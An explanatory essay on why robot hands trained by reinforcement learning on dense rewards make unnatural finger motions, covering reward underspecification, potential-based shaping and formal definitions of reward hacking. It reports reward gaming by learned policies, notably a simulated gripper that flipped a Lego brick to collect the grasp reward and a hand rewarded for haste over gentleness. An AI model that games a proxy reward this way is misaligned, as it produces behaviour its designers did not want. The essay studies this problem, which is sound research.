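# Unnatural robot hand motions and what they show about dense rewards

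## How a robot hand learns from a dense reward, and the odd motions that result

A dexterous robot hand is a mechanical hand with several independently moving fingers, usually modeled on the human hand. Engineers want such hands because tools, lids and door handles suit human fingers, and because a gripper with two flat jaws holds a hammer poorly when the hammer hits something. Writing a control program for such a hand is hard because twenty or more joints have to move together while contacts between the fingers and the object keep forming and breaking.

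Many researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program controls the hand, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts itself by trial and error to raise the score. Most of the practice takes place in simulation, where dropping a hammer does no damage. The method works, but the hands often finish the job with finger motions that no person would make. They wedge a tool against the backs of two fingers, or work a door latch with a strange turn of the wrist. The scores mostly measure where the object is, so they may leave the fingers free to do almost anything. How much freedom they leave affects how a designer should specify the motion a machine ought to make.

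### One task, two kinds of reward

Suppose a five-fingered robot hand has to pick up a ball from a table and carry it to a point in the air. The rule that controls the hand is called its *policy*. Here, the policy is a neural network that turns what the robot senses into joint commands many times a second. In the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Relocate*, the version of this task now in public use, the network takes in 39 numbers, which give the joint angles and the relative positions of the palm, ball and target. It outputs 30 numbers, which give a desired position for each of the hand's 24 joints and for six more that move the arm.

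After every step the simulator pays a reward, which is a single number. The total over an attempt is the *return*, and training aims to make it as large as possible on average:

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 received after 100 steps adds about 3.7 to the return.

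The simplest choice is a *sparse reward*, which rewards the hand only when the task is complete. The Farama version gives 10 for success and −0.1 per step otherwise. A failed attempt of 200 steps therefore totals −20 before discounting, whether the hand waved in the air or lost the ball just short of the target. This reward matches the designer's goal exactly, but a hand at the start of training can learn almost nothing from it.

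The reason lies in how the learner improves. In a large family of algorithms, the policy gradient methods, the policy picks its commands partly at random. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm shifts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$g = \operatorname{mean}_{(s,a)}\left[\hat{A}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The mean is taken over every step of every attempt in the batch. The factor $\hat{A}(s,a)$ is the estimated advantage of giving command $a$ in situation $s$, which is how much better things went afterwards than they usually go from there. Commands with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely. Random movements of thirty joints almost never close a hand around a ball and carry it away. If no attempt in the batch reaches the target, all attempts score the same, the advantages are zero, and $g$ gives no direction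 for improvement.

A *dense reward* avoids this problem by rewarding measured progress at every step, such as a shrinking distance first between palm and ball, then between ball and target. *Reward shaping* means adding such progress terms to get learning started. The drawback is that the designer must guess which intermediate steps lead to success, and the learner will optimize for those steps as strongly as for the goal.

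### The 2017 experiment

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues used a simulated copy of Adroit, a robot hand built for research. It has four joints in each of the index, middle and ring fingers, five each in the thumb and little finger, and two in the wrist. To find out whether existing algorithms could handle a hand this complex, they had the algorithms learn from scratch before introducing any human demonstrations.

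Besides the ball task, the hand had three others. In one, its base was fixed and it had to turn a pen to match a target orientation. In another, it had to undo a stiff latch and swing a door open. In the last, it had to pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a board. All four tasks are still in use, and the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hand* lists each with a dense and a sparse variant.

The experiments compared two algorithms. The natural policy gradient (NPG) follows the direction $g$ above, but rescales each update so that the policy's behaviour changes by a controlled amount. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a second network to predict returns and adjusts the policy towards commands with high predicted returns. DDPG can learn from fewer attempts when it works, but it is sensitive to its settings.

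With sparse rewards, neither DDPG nor NPG made progress on three of the four tasks, because random exploration never produced a success to learn from. The exception was the pen task, presumably because the pen is already in the hand and loose finger movements sometimes turn it the right way. Rajeswaran and colleagues then shaped the rewards, which they describe as careful and laborious work. DDPG still failed despite considerable tuning, but NPG learned all four tasks. The table gives the hours of robot practice NPG needed to reach a 90% success rate, at 200 two-second attempts per round of learning.

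| Task | Success means | Shaped reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | ball close to the target point | 98 hours | never |
| Hammer | whole nail inside the board | 50 hours | never |
| Door | door touches its stopper | 16.2 hours | never |
| Pen | orientation matches the target | 96 hours | 322 hours |

The dense rewards produced successful policies, but the hand moved oddly. Rajeswaran and colleagues print four still frames of these policies. In one, the hand picks up the ball with a finger in a position they call socially unacceptable. Two show an unnatural grasp on the hammer, and the last shows the hand unlatching the door with an unnatural use of the wrist. The policies were also brittle. One that had learned to move a particular ball did badly when the experimenters changed the ball's size or mass.

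Rajeswaran and colleagues asked, among other things, whether the learned movements would be safe on real hardware and whether they would look human. They answered with the frames and a video, remarking that the quality of a behaviour is "hard to mathematically quantify". The researchers picked the four frames themselves, so the frames show that such motions occur but not how often. All four come from a single algorithm, because the other one never learned. Nobody measured force or joint speed, so the frames cannot show whether the movements would be safe on hardware. The researchers blamed the odd motions on the way human knowledge had entered the training. They argued that people have a good mental model of how to pick up a hammer but have trouble turning it into a mathematical reward.

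### A complaint that has lasted

The 2017 experiment's conclusions about algorithms are out of date. Researchers now run large numbers of simulated hands in parallel on graphics processors, and the results carry over to real machines. In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for a 22-joint hand on a 7-joint arm, using a dense reward for moving random tool-shaped objects to random poses. The policy then handled real hammers, brushes, markers and screwdrivers that were not used in training.

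The odd motions have persisted with newer algorithms. Qin, Wu and colleagues wrote in *DexMV* (2022) that robot hands trained only by reinforcement learning adopt unnatural behaviour. Zhang, Clegg and colleagues describe "unnatural and jerky motion" in *Learning to Transfer In-Hand Manipulations Using a Greedy Shape Curriculum* (2023), and Shi, Liu and colleagues warn in *Learning Adaptive Dexterous Grasping from Single Demonstrations* (2025) that grasps from hand-tuned rewards can look unnatural compared with human ones. These remarks deserve somewhat less weight because each is a line in an introduction or a survey of earlier work, made without supporting measurements to motivate a method that learns from human motion.

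In *EigenDEXplore*, Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) retrained a policy in an adapted version of the SimToolReal set-up and ran it on a real hand that had to hammer, wipe, scoop and brush. The policy usually held the tool in an odd three-finger pinch, with the pad of the middle finger pressing it against the backs of the two neighbouring fingers. It often needed several tries to lift the tool, could hardly turn it in the hand, and let it slip, since the backs of the fingers offer little friction. On average it completed 33% of the prescribed motion. Gupta and colleagues had also removed the original system's limit on sideways finger movement, which may have made this grip more likely.

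In *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the original SimToolReal policy further on twelve everyday objects in simulation and again saw unnatural grasps that were useless for the object's purpose. They attribute these grasps to a reward that specifies where the object should end up but not how it gets there, so a policy could grab a hammer by the head and still satisfy the goal.

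A policy can still produce odd motions when it has a human recording to follow. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *DexDuet* that two robot hands can move an object accurately along a path taken from a human recording while touching the wrong parts of the object or sliding their fingers over its surface.

### Three things a designer may want from the motion

These papers use "unnatural" for several different faults. It helps to distinguish the things a designer might want from a motion besides completing the task. An *unstated preference* is any of these that no term in the reward measures. Three such preferences come up repeatedly.

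*Plausibility* is how much a motion looks like one a person could and would make. It is the hardest of the three to measure, and recent attempts still rely on the judgment of people or an AI model. *DexTaG* (2026) reports a user vote on how natural various grasps of a marker pen looked, in which the paper's own method took 55.8% of 165 votes. *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, to score how closely a grasp, shown as a sequence of images, resembles human motion.

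The *safety* of a motion is how little it risks harming people, objects or the robot through force, speed or collision. In *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), a policy that learned to control the arm and fingers together through reinforcement learning alone succeeded in 1 of 33 real trials, and the main problem was unsafe, jerky arm motion. According to *RBGA* (2026), most work on dexterous hands still sets no explicit safety constraints, although a bad move during contact can damage the hand or its surroundings. Researchers who do address safety usually subtract a penalty from the reward or end the attempt early, according to *MDPO* (2026).

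*Wear* is the gradual damage that motion does to motors, gears, tendons and joints. It depends heavily on the machine. The Shadow hand, a widely used five-fingered model, moves its joints with opposed pairs of tendons. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this as a reason why the hand wears out more easily and why gentle practice is useful. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports that the fingers of another model, the LEAP Hand, worked loose with repeated use.

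Whether a preference is unstated depends on the reward, and designers write down some preferences more readily than others. Kedia and colleagues subtract a penalty for joint speed, in part to reduce wear. For safety, they narrow the sideways range of the fingers so that the fingers cannot damage one another, and they end any training attempt in which the force on the table passes 100 newtons. Their reward has no term for resembling a human hand.

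Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is low in human hand movements. Qin and colleagues keep it low in their robot motions to make them look more natural and to limit wear on the machine. Human-looking motion is not necessarily better for the machine in general, however.

OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes policies for a Shadow hand that learned many familiar human grasps without human demonstrations or a reward for human likeness, which shows that the method does not inevitably produce odd motions. For precision grips, though, the policies tended to use the little finger where a person would use the index or middle finger, which looks odd. The Shadow hand's little finger has one more joint than its neighbours, which may make it better suited to these grips, and nothing suggests that using it caused any harm. The rude finger of 2017 may be another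 harmless oddity, since it might have embarrassed the hand's owner but did not endanger the ball.

The reverse case, a motion that looks natural but is bad for the hand, is harder to spot because force isn't visible in a picture. A fingertip pinch can look the same at two newtons as at twenty, even though the gears and tendons carry ten times the load. Similarly, a quick flick of the fingers could look human but be too fast for the hand. The LEAP Hand's parts bend under load and its joints overshoot in fast movements, so *Cross-Embodiment* restricted several joints and capped the speed below what the motors allow.

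An odd-looking motion has four possible explanations, and the motion alone does not show which is right or prove that the policy is dangerous or destructive. The reward may not specify how the fingers should move, so natural and odd motions get about the same return and the policy learns one or the other by chance. The reward may favour the odd motion because some progress term is higher for it than for the motion the designer had in mind. The search may have missed a motion with a higher return. Gupta and colleagues suspect this of their three-finger pinch, since changing only the random exploration led to an ordinary fingertip grasp. Finally, the motion may be appropriate for a hand that differs from ours.

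## The view that the reward leaves the finger motion undecided

A hand may carry a ball equally well with its spare fingers tucked in or sticking out. If the reward does not measure the position of those fingers, the policy learns one version or the other by chance. The case for this view can start with the reward for the ball task, which is short and public.

### What the ball task pays for

The maintained version of the task may differ in detail from the 2017 one, but the Farama Foundation lists every term of its dense reward. Write $d_{pb}$ for the distance from palm to ball, $d_{pt}$ for palm to target and $d_{bt}$ for ball to target, all in metres, and $z$ for the height of the ball. Each step then pays

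$$r = -0.1\,d_{pb} + \mathbf{1}[z>0.04]\,(1 - 0.5\,d_{pt} - 0.5\,d_{bt}) + 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[d_{bt}<0.1] + 20\cdot\mathbf{1}[d_{bt}<0.05]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first term draws the palm towards the ball. Once the ball is more than 4 cm up, the hand earns 1 per step, minus half the palm's distance and half the ball's distance from the target. A ball within 10 cm of the target earns another 10, and a ball within 5 cm earns 20 on top of that.

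Suppose the hand has lifted the ball and holds it 3 cm from the target, with the palm 6 cm from the ball and 7 cm from the target. The step earns

$$-0.006 + 1 - 0.035 - 0.015 + 10 + 20 = 30.944$$

This sum depends only on three distances and a height. The policy commands 30 joints, 22 of them in the fingers, but the formula includes no finger angle, speed or force. If the palm and the ball stay where they are, the reward for the step is about 30.94 however the fingers move.

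The fingers have to keep the ball in the air, so gravity and friction rule out most finger positions even though the reward does not. Many positions are still possible. If the thumb, index and middle fingers hold the ball, the ring and little fingers, which have nine joints between them, can take any position that doesn't knock it loose. The finger that Rajeswaran and colleagues found socially unacceptable could well have been one that wasn't holding the ball.

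Suppose we measure wear as one unit for every radian that a finger joint travels. This measure is invented for illustration and appears in no published reward. In one grasp, the spare fingers rest, while in the other, each of their nine joints travels 0.02 radians per step. Over 150 steps of holding the ball, both grasps earn 4,641.6 before discounting, but the first produces 0 units of wear from the spare fingers and the second produces 27. The resting grasp would be better for the hand's tendons, but the reward doesn't include wear, so it gives the learner no basis for preferring that grasp.

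The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hammer*, which belongs to the same set of tasks, does penalize fidgeting. It subtracts 0.01 times the norm of all the joint velocities (the square root of the sum of their squares) from the reward. The penalty is small, since a norm of 10 lowers the reward by 0.1 per step, while a nail driven to within a centimetre of the board adds at least 75. It is still enough to decide between motions that would otherwise earn exactly the same reward. But it doesn't affect how the hand grips the hammer, because a hand that keeps still in a peculiar grip incurs no penalty.

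Rewards for other hands have similar gaps. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, compared the papers and released code of 21 methods for turning an object within the hand. Almost all of them reward progress towards the wanted rotation, and about half penalize effort, which should reduce wear somewhat. Only four have any term for contact or force, and one of those four penalizes contact between the object and the table, which is unrelated to how the fingers hold the object. A penalty in the code may also have no effect. The code for PenSpin, a method for spinning a pen, includes a penalty on the hand's commands, but every released configuration multiplies it by zero.

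### The near-optimal set

The general idea comes from research on predictive models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the kind it trained on. Such a procedure can return a bad predictor even when a good one exists, because the two score about the same on the held-out data and the procedure has no other test.

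D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.45$ and $D = 4$. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic and about 12% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of forecasts that fitted the early data identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting program started.

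The same definition works for policies, with return in place of predictive accuracy. Let $\eta^*$ be the best achievable return. The *near-optimal set* contains every policy whose return lies within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : \eta(\pi) \ge \eta^* - \varepsilon\}$$

Now let $C(\pi)$ measure an unstated preference, such as wear per attempt. The reward is *underspecified* relative to $C$ if

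$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_\varepsilon} C(\pi) - \inf_{\pi \in \Pi_\varepsilon} C(\pi) > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference the designer would mind. In words, some policies that are about as good as possible by the reward differ noticeably in wear. If both grasps of the ball belong to the near-optimal set, the ball reward is underspecified relative to the invented wear cost for any $\delta$ below 27.

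A reward can only be underspecified relative to a particular preference. The hammer reward constrains joint speed more than the ball reward does, but it may leave the grip just as undecided. Similarly, *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines underspecification by the other properties a user wants from a model, such as fairness, interpretability or accuracy on unfamiliar data.

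They also measure its degree as the share of all possible models that fit the data well but disagree on unfamiliar inputs. A similar measure would be useful for hands, because the definition above requires only one odd policy in the near-optimal set, even if a billion others are calm. Odd policies would have to be common in the set, or at least easy for the learner to reach, to explain why researchers keep seeing odd motions.

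The one difference between the hand and D'Amour and colleagues' predictors is that two hand policies can fidget in visibly different ways even in the simulator where they were trained, whereas the predictors look alike on familiar data and separate when conditions change. Training leaves the difference in fidgeting uncorrected only because the reward does not measure it.

Statisticians call a choice among many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, December 2025) applies the term to policies, but with a narrower meaning. The policies must visit the same states and choose the same actions, and differ only internally, for instance in which inputs influence them most. Two policies that move a hand's fingers differently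 would not qualify. Gross and colleagues treat it as already well known that one objective can have several optimal strategies.

The experimenters trained 100 neural networks to copy the best possible driver of a simulated taxi, changing only the random seed. On a task of five jobs, 82 of the networks behaved identically. The experimenters confirmed this by computing every situation the taxi could reach instead of sampling trips. They then gave five of these 82 networks a task of seven jobs. One still succeeded every time, another succeeded 94% of the time, a third about 18%, and two always failed. So if two robot hands perform the same flawless motion in training, a designer cannot conclude that they will handle a new object alike.

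*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) measures the variety in a near-optimal set by comparing how often policies visit each state and take each action there. It uses this measure to bound how many queries an outside auditor needs, and as the title suggests, the number can be very large. A batch of attempts is enough to check a policy's return, but even if the return is high, someone still has to examine the behaviour.

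### Why shaping cannot break a tie

A designer who dislikes the fidgeting might try adding more progress terms. One well-known family of them is certain not to help. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what a designer can add to a reward without changing which policies are best. Their method starts from a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every situation, such as minus the distance to a goal. For each step from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the designer adds

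$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

so that the hand gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Over the whole attempt, the discounted additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t F_t = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If $\Phi$ is bounded, the final term goes to zero because $\gamma$ is less than 1. The total therefore depends only on the starting state and is the same for every policy from that start. Adding it doesn't change which policies are near-optimal, and two grasps that tied before still tie.

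The result holds even for a potential that depends on the finger pose. Let $\Phi$ be minus the distance between the current finger pose and some natural pose, let the hand start one unit away, and let $\gamma$ be 0.99. A policy that moves the fingers into the natural pose on the first step gains 1 on that step and 0 from then on. A policy that leaves the fingers where they are gains $-0.99 + 1 = 0.01$ on every step, which gives a discounted sum of $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$. Both policies have the same discounted total, so the reward does not favour the natural pose overall, even though moving into it earns more on the first step.

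Real attempts stop after a fixed number of steps, which leaves a remainder of $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ in the return if training treats the time limit as the end of the task. After 200 steps, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.13, so the odd policy in the example would have a return about 0.13 lower. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes this difference.

Ng and colleagues recommended setting the potential to the best return still achievable from each situation, because a learner with that information hardly has to look ahead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the resulting reward is zero for each of the best actions and negative for all others. It would be hard to design a denser reward, yet two grasps that tie for best both earn zero.

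Potential-based shaping can affect which of two tied grasps a hand learns, but only by changing the search, since it leaves the goal unchanged. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied learners that keep a running estimate of the return from each action. Adding a potential-based reward makes such a learner update in the same way as one that began with different estimates and no added reward.

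Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition to the reward can change the best policy in some task. To break a tie between motions, the designer needs one of these other additions, such as a penalty at every step for wear or for an awkward pose. Such a penalty does not cancel out, and to write it the designer has to state which motions are preferred.

The distance terms in the ball reward are not potential-based, because they penalize the distance itself at every step instead of rewarding a change in it. They therefore affect which policies are best, and together with the bonuses they favor speed. The two grasps of the ball tie because the formula contains nothing about fingers. The theorem does not explain this tie, but it implies that potential-based shaping would not have broken it.

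### What decides when the reward does not

A training run begins with a network whose weights are random. Before any learning, these weights give the hand a default pose, perhaps with the ring finger a little straighter than the others. The random seed, the number from which the computer generates its pseudorandom numbers, determines the initial weights, the positions of the ball and target, and the noise that makes the hand try new motions.

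That noise usually works on each joint separately. The network proposes a command $\mu_j$ for joint $j$, and the program adds a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ to get the command $a_j$ that the joint receives. With the policy gradient from the previous section, each step of practice pushes the network's proposal for that joint in proportion to

$$\hat{A}\,\frac{a_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

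The advantage $\hat{A}$ is one number for the whole hand. When an attempt goes well, the update reinforces the thumb's squeeze, which held the ball, along with whatever the ring finger was doing, even though that didn't help. Across infinitely many attempts, the updates to an irrelevant finger's motion would average out to zero. A real batch is finite, so they leave a small change in a random direction. Nothing corrects these changes, so the finger's motion drifts from one round to the next.

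Chance has more lasting effects on the grip. Early in training, a few lucky attempts lift the ball in one particular way. The policy shifts towards that grip, and later attempts vary it instead of trying others, so the chance grip persists. Independent noise on thirty joints also does not tend to curl the fingers together as a person would, so the first grip to work need not resemble a human one. Gupta and colleagues' three-finger pinch, which disappeared under different exploration, fits this account. It fits a failed search equally well, because a change of grip alone does not show whether the two grips were equally good.

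The learning algorithm may favor some motions over others that earn the same reward. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, proved that a very simple algorithm, with no built-in encouragement to explore, favors the more random policies among the optimal ones. Their proof covers a simplified linear setting, which is very different from a neural network controlling a hand, but it shows that the choice among equally rewarded policies need not be left to chance. A consistent bias in the algorithm could produce the same odd motion in run after run, even if the reward doesn't favor that motion.

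D'Amour and colleagues test whether a training task leaves a behaviour undecided by retraining a model several times, changing only the seed or some equally arbitrary choice. If the task itself conflicts with what the user wants, every copy should have the same fault. If the task leaves the matter open, the copies should score alike but have different faults. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier this way. The copies agreed closely on ordinary test images, at 75.9% accuracy with a spread of 0.11 points, but their robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images varied far more. For a robot hand, different motions across seeds at equal return would be good evidence that the reward had left the motion undecided. If every seed produced the same odd grip, the cause could be the reward, the algorithm or the build of the hand, and the test would not show which.

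*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a robot arm with a two-jawed gripper. Policies trained under one reward but with different seeds could behave quite differently. In a task that required putting a peg in a hole, some policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but needed such exact timing that it tended to fail on the real robot. The reward already penalized large or rapidly changing commands, but that evidently did not prevent the juggling. To address this, Yin and colleagues trained several policies, disturbed their commands with noise, and kept the one that still succeeded most often.

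A gripper can hold a peg in far fewer ways than a hand can hold a ball, so we would expect more variety from a hand. But policies that all succeed at the task may still earn different returns. We would have to measure whether natural and odd motions of a real hand earn the same return.

### The objection that exact ties are rare

Two different motions will hardly ever earn exactly the same return. The ball reward slightly favors some grips over others because it penalizes the distance between palm and ball. Suppose a fingertip grasp holds the ball in the same place as the grasp above but keeps the palm 2 cm further from both ball and target. It earns 0.002 less per step on one term and 0.010 less on another, a total of 1.8 less over 150 steps. A perfect optimizer would therefore never choose the fingertip grasp.

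A real learner would struggle to notice a loss of 1.8, which is about 0.04% of the 4,641.6 that the closer grasp earns. Returns vary a great deal from attempt to attempt, because the ball and target start in random places and the hand sometimes drops the ball. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 500. The average return over a batch of 200 attempts, the number used in 2017, is then uncertain by about $500/\sqrt{200} \approx 35$. A difference of 1.8 is much smaller than that, so chance can decide which motion the hand learns, much as it would in an exact tie. This is why the definition of the near-optimal set allows a margin, $\varepsilon$. A sensible $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference in return that training can reliably detect.

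Near-ties also make the best policy sensitive to small changes in the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) is about language models, but it analyses this sensitivity mathematically for decision problems in general. If a designer changes the reward by at most $\Delta$ per step, the best achievable return after any given action changes by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a change of 0.001 per step can therefore move these returns by no more than 0.1. The returns change gradually with the reward, but if those of two grasps were 0.05 apart, this change could reverse their order and switch the best policy entirely from one grasp to the other.

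A designer can add a tiny reward term to decide between finger motions that earn almost the same return, and Xu discusses such terms as tie-breakers. A tiny error in the reward can also decide the motion. Xu proves that rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random removes the sudden jumps, but the policy then earns less return, and a robot hand would probably fidget more.

The reply from training noise has a limit, because random pushes partly cancel from one round to the next while a consistent pull of 1.8 accumulates. Given enough rounds, the pull can outweigh the noise, at least where the hand can change its grip gradually without dropping the ball. Training has also grown much larger since 2017. Among the papers in Abuelsamen's survey that state how many simulated environments they ran at once, the median is 8,192. One attempt in each would cut the illustrative uncertainty from 35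 to about 5.5, which is about three times the pull instead of about twenty. More practice therefore narrows the margin within which the reward leaves a motion undecided, and some of the odd motions that chance could have produced in 2017 may need another explanation today.

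## The view that the reward favours the odd motion, or that the search missed a better one

If a hand still moves oddly after a training run large enough to detect small differences in return, chance becomes a weaker explanation and two others deserve more attention. The odd motion may earn a higher return than the natural one, or the natural motion may earn more but the learner never found it. A better search would fix a missed motion, but if the reward favours the odd motion, it would only make the hand better at exploiting a bad reward.

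### A definition of reward hacking

A reward is *misspecified* if it scores an unwanted behaviour above the wanted one. Researchers call the result of maximizing such a reward *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the *proxy*, which is the reward the designer wrote, with the *true reward*, which would measure everything the designer wants. Let $\eta_1$ be a policy's return under the proxy and $\eta_2$ its return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

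$$\eta_1(\pi) < \eta_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \eta_2(\pi) > \eta_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the behaviour worse. Neither policy has to be the best available, because real training often doesn't find the best one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the robot may skip the kitchen, but the proxy never scores a less clean house above a cleaner one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

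The neglected kitchen resembles the idle fingers of the previous section. The ball reward scores a calm grasp and a fidgeting one equally. A reward is hackable only if it reverses the true ranking of some pair, so this pair does not make the ball reward hackable, but some other pair will. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies include every degree of randomness, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards scores every policy the same.

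The two grasps show why. Suppose they earn exactly the same proxy reward, and we alter the fidgeting policy so that it delivers the ball one step sooner in one attempt out of a thousand. It now earns slightly more than the calm grasp while still wearing out the tendons, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. The same problem arises even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and corrects a more encouraging one, which guarantees a useful, unhackable proxy for almost any finite list of policies. But a neural network's weights can vary continuously, so its possible policies do not form such a list.

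Nearly every practical reward is therefore hackable, so calling a reward hackable is not enough to explain a particular odd motion. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition too strict and define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, a reference way of behaving. Their definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse than the base policy under the true reward.

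Whether a robot hand's odd motion counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy it is compared with. If the base policy imitates a person carrying the ball, a violent snatch could well count as hacking. If the base policy is an untrained hand that never lifts the ball, almost any successful carry is an improvement, however strange it looks. To explain an odd motion by a misspecified reward, we need to show that it gets more reward than a natural motion that does the same job.

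### The ball reward pays for haste

The ball reward could plausibly produce such a difference. An attempt at the Farama Foundation's task lasts 200 steps and does not end when the ball arrives. While the ball is in the inner goal zone, within 5 cm of the target, the hand earns both bonuses at every step until the attempt ends. If the ball arrives one step sooner, a step of holding, which earns about 30.9, replaces a step of carrying, which earns at most 1 outside the bonus zones, so each step saved adds about 30 to the return.

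This gain is about 17 times the 1.8 difference between the closer grasp and the fingertip grasp over a whole attempt, and more than five times the illustrative uncertainty of 5.5 for a batch of 8,192 attempts. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ lowers the gain to about 18 for a ball that arrives at step 49 instead of step 50. A learner may therefore quickly learn which of two grips is faster, even if it cannot distinguish them by their palm distance.

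Suppose one policy snatches the ball and gets it to the target by step 50, while another picks it up gently and gets there at step 60. The first policy receives about 300 more reward. If 200 steps take two seconds, the length of the attempts in 2017, it is a tenth of a second faster. The snatch may involve more force and jerk, but no term in the reward penalises either.

A small tie-breaking penalty would not be enough here. At the hammer task's rate for joint speed, a snatching hand whose velocity norm stayed at 10 for all 200 steps would lose 20, and would still finish 280 ahead of a gentle hand that received no penalty. The designer presumably wants the ball to arrive soon. But if the designer would rather wait a tenth of a second than have the hand slam into the table, the reward is misspecified, because delay loses a lot of reward and roughness loses none.

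The premium explains hurried motion better than it explains an odd grip. A raised ring finger earns nothing extra unless raising it gets the ball to the target sooner. An odd grip might save time, for instance if the hand scoops up the ball with whichever fingers reach it first instead of arranging the thumb and fingertips around it. But a person in a hurry also moves fast, and a fast natural grasp could earn the same premium, so the formula doesn't show that speed requires an odd grip.

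### The brick that a robot turned over

A well-known case shows how a staged reward can favour something the designer did not intend. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, so they added rewards for the earlier stages. The arm received 0.125 per step for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for having the bricks stacked.

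The 3 cm rule was supposed to detect a grasp, on the assumption that the brick could be that high only if the gripper held it. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues found that the robot sometimes collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over without holding it, because they had measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. DeepMind (2020) identifies this point as the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns over.

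The published reward values suggest that the flipped brick, usually explained as pure misspecification, was also a failure of search. A robot that flips the brick at once and leaves it there collects at most $150 \times 0.25 = 37.5$ for grasping, while Popov and colleagues report that policies which stack reliably average more than 100. If these values applied when the flipping occurred, stacking earned far more than flipping, and a perfect optimizer would have stacked the bricks. The reward was still hackable, because a quick flip earned more than a slow, real grasp.

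In a similar failure from the same experiments, the robot held the brick and did not stack it. The reward was staged, so letting go ended the 0.25 per step for grasping before the 1 per step for stacking began. Stacking would have earned more in the long run, but the search did not get past the initial loss.

Changing where practice attempts started helped, even with the same final goal. When Popov and colleagues started attempts at points along the path of an already trained controller, the reward for stacking was enough by itself, and every run learned the task within a million steps. In 2026, Yin and colleagues reported similar results for their gripper tasks. The range of starting situations largely determined whether learning succeeded, and moderate changes to the reward weights made little difference.

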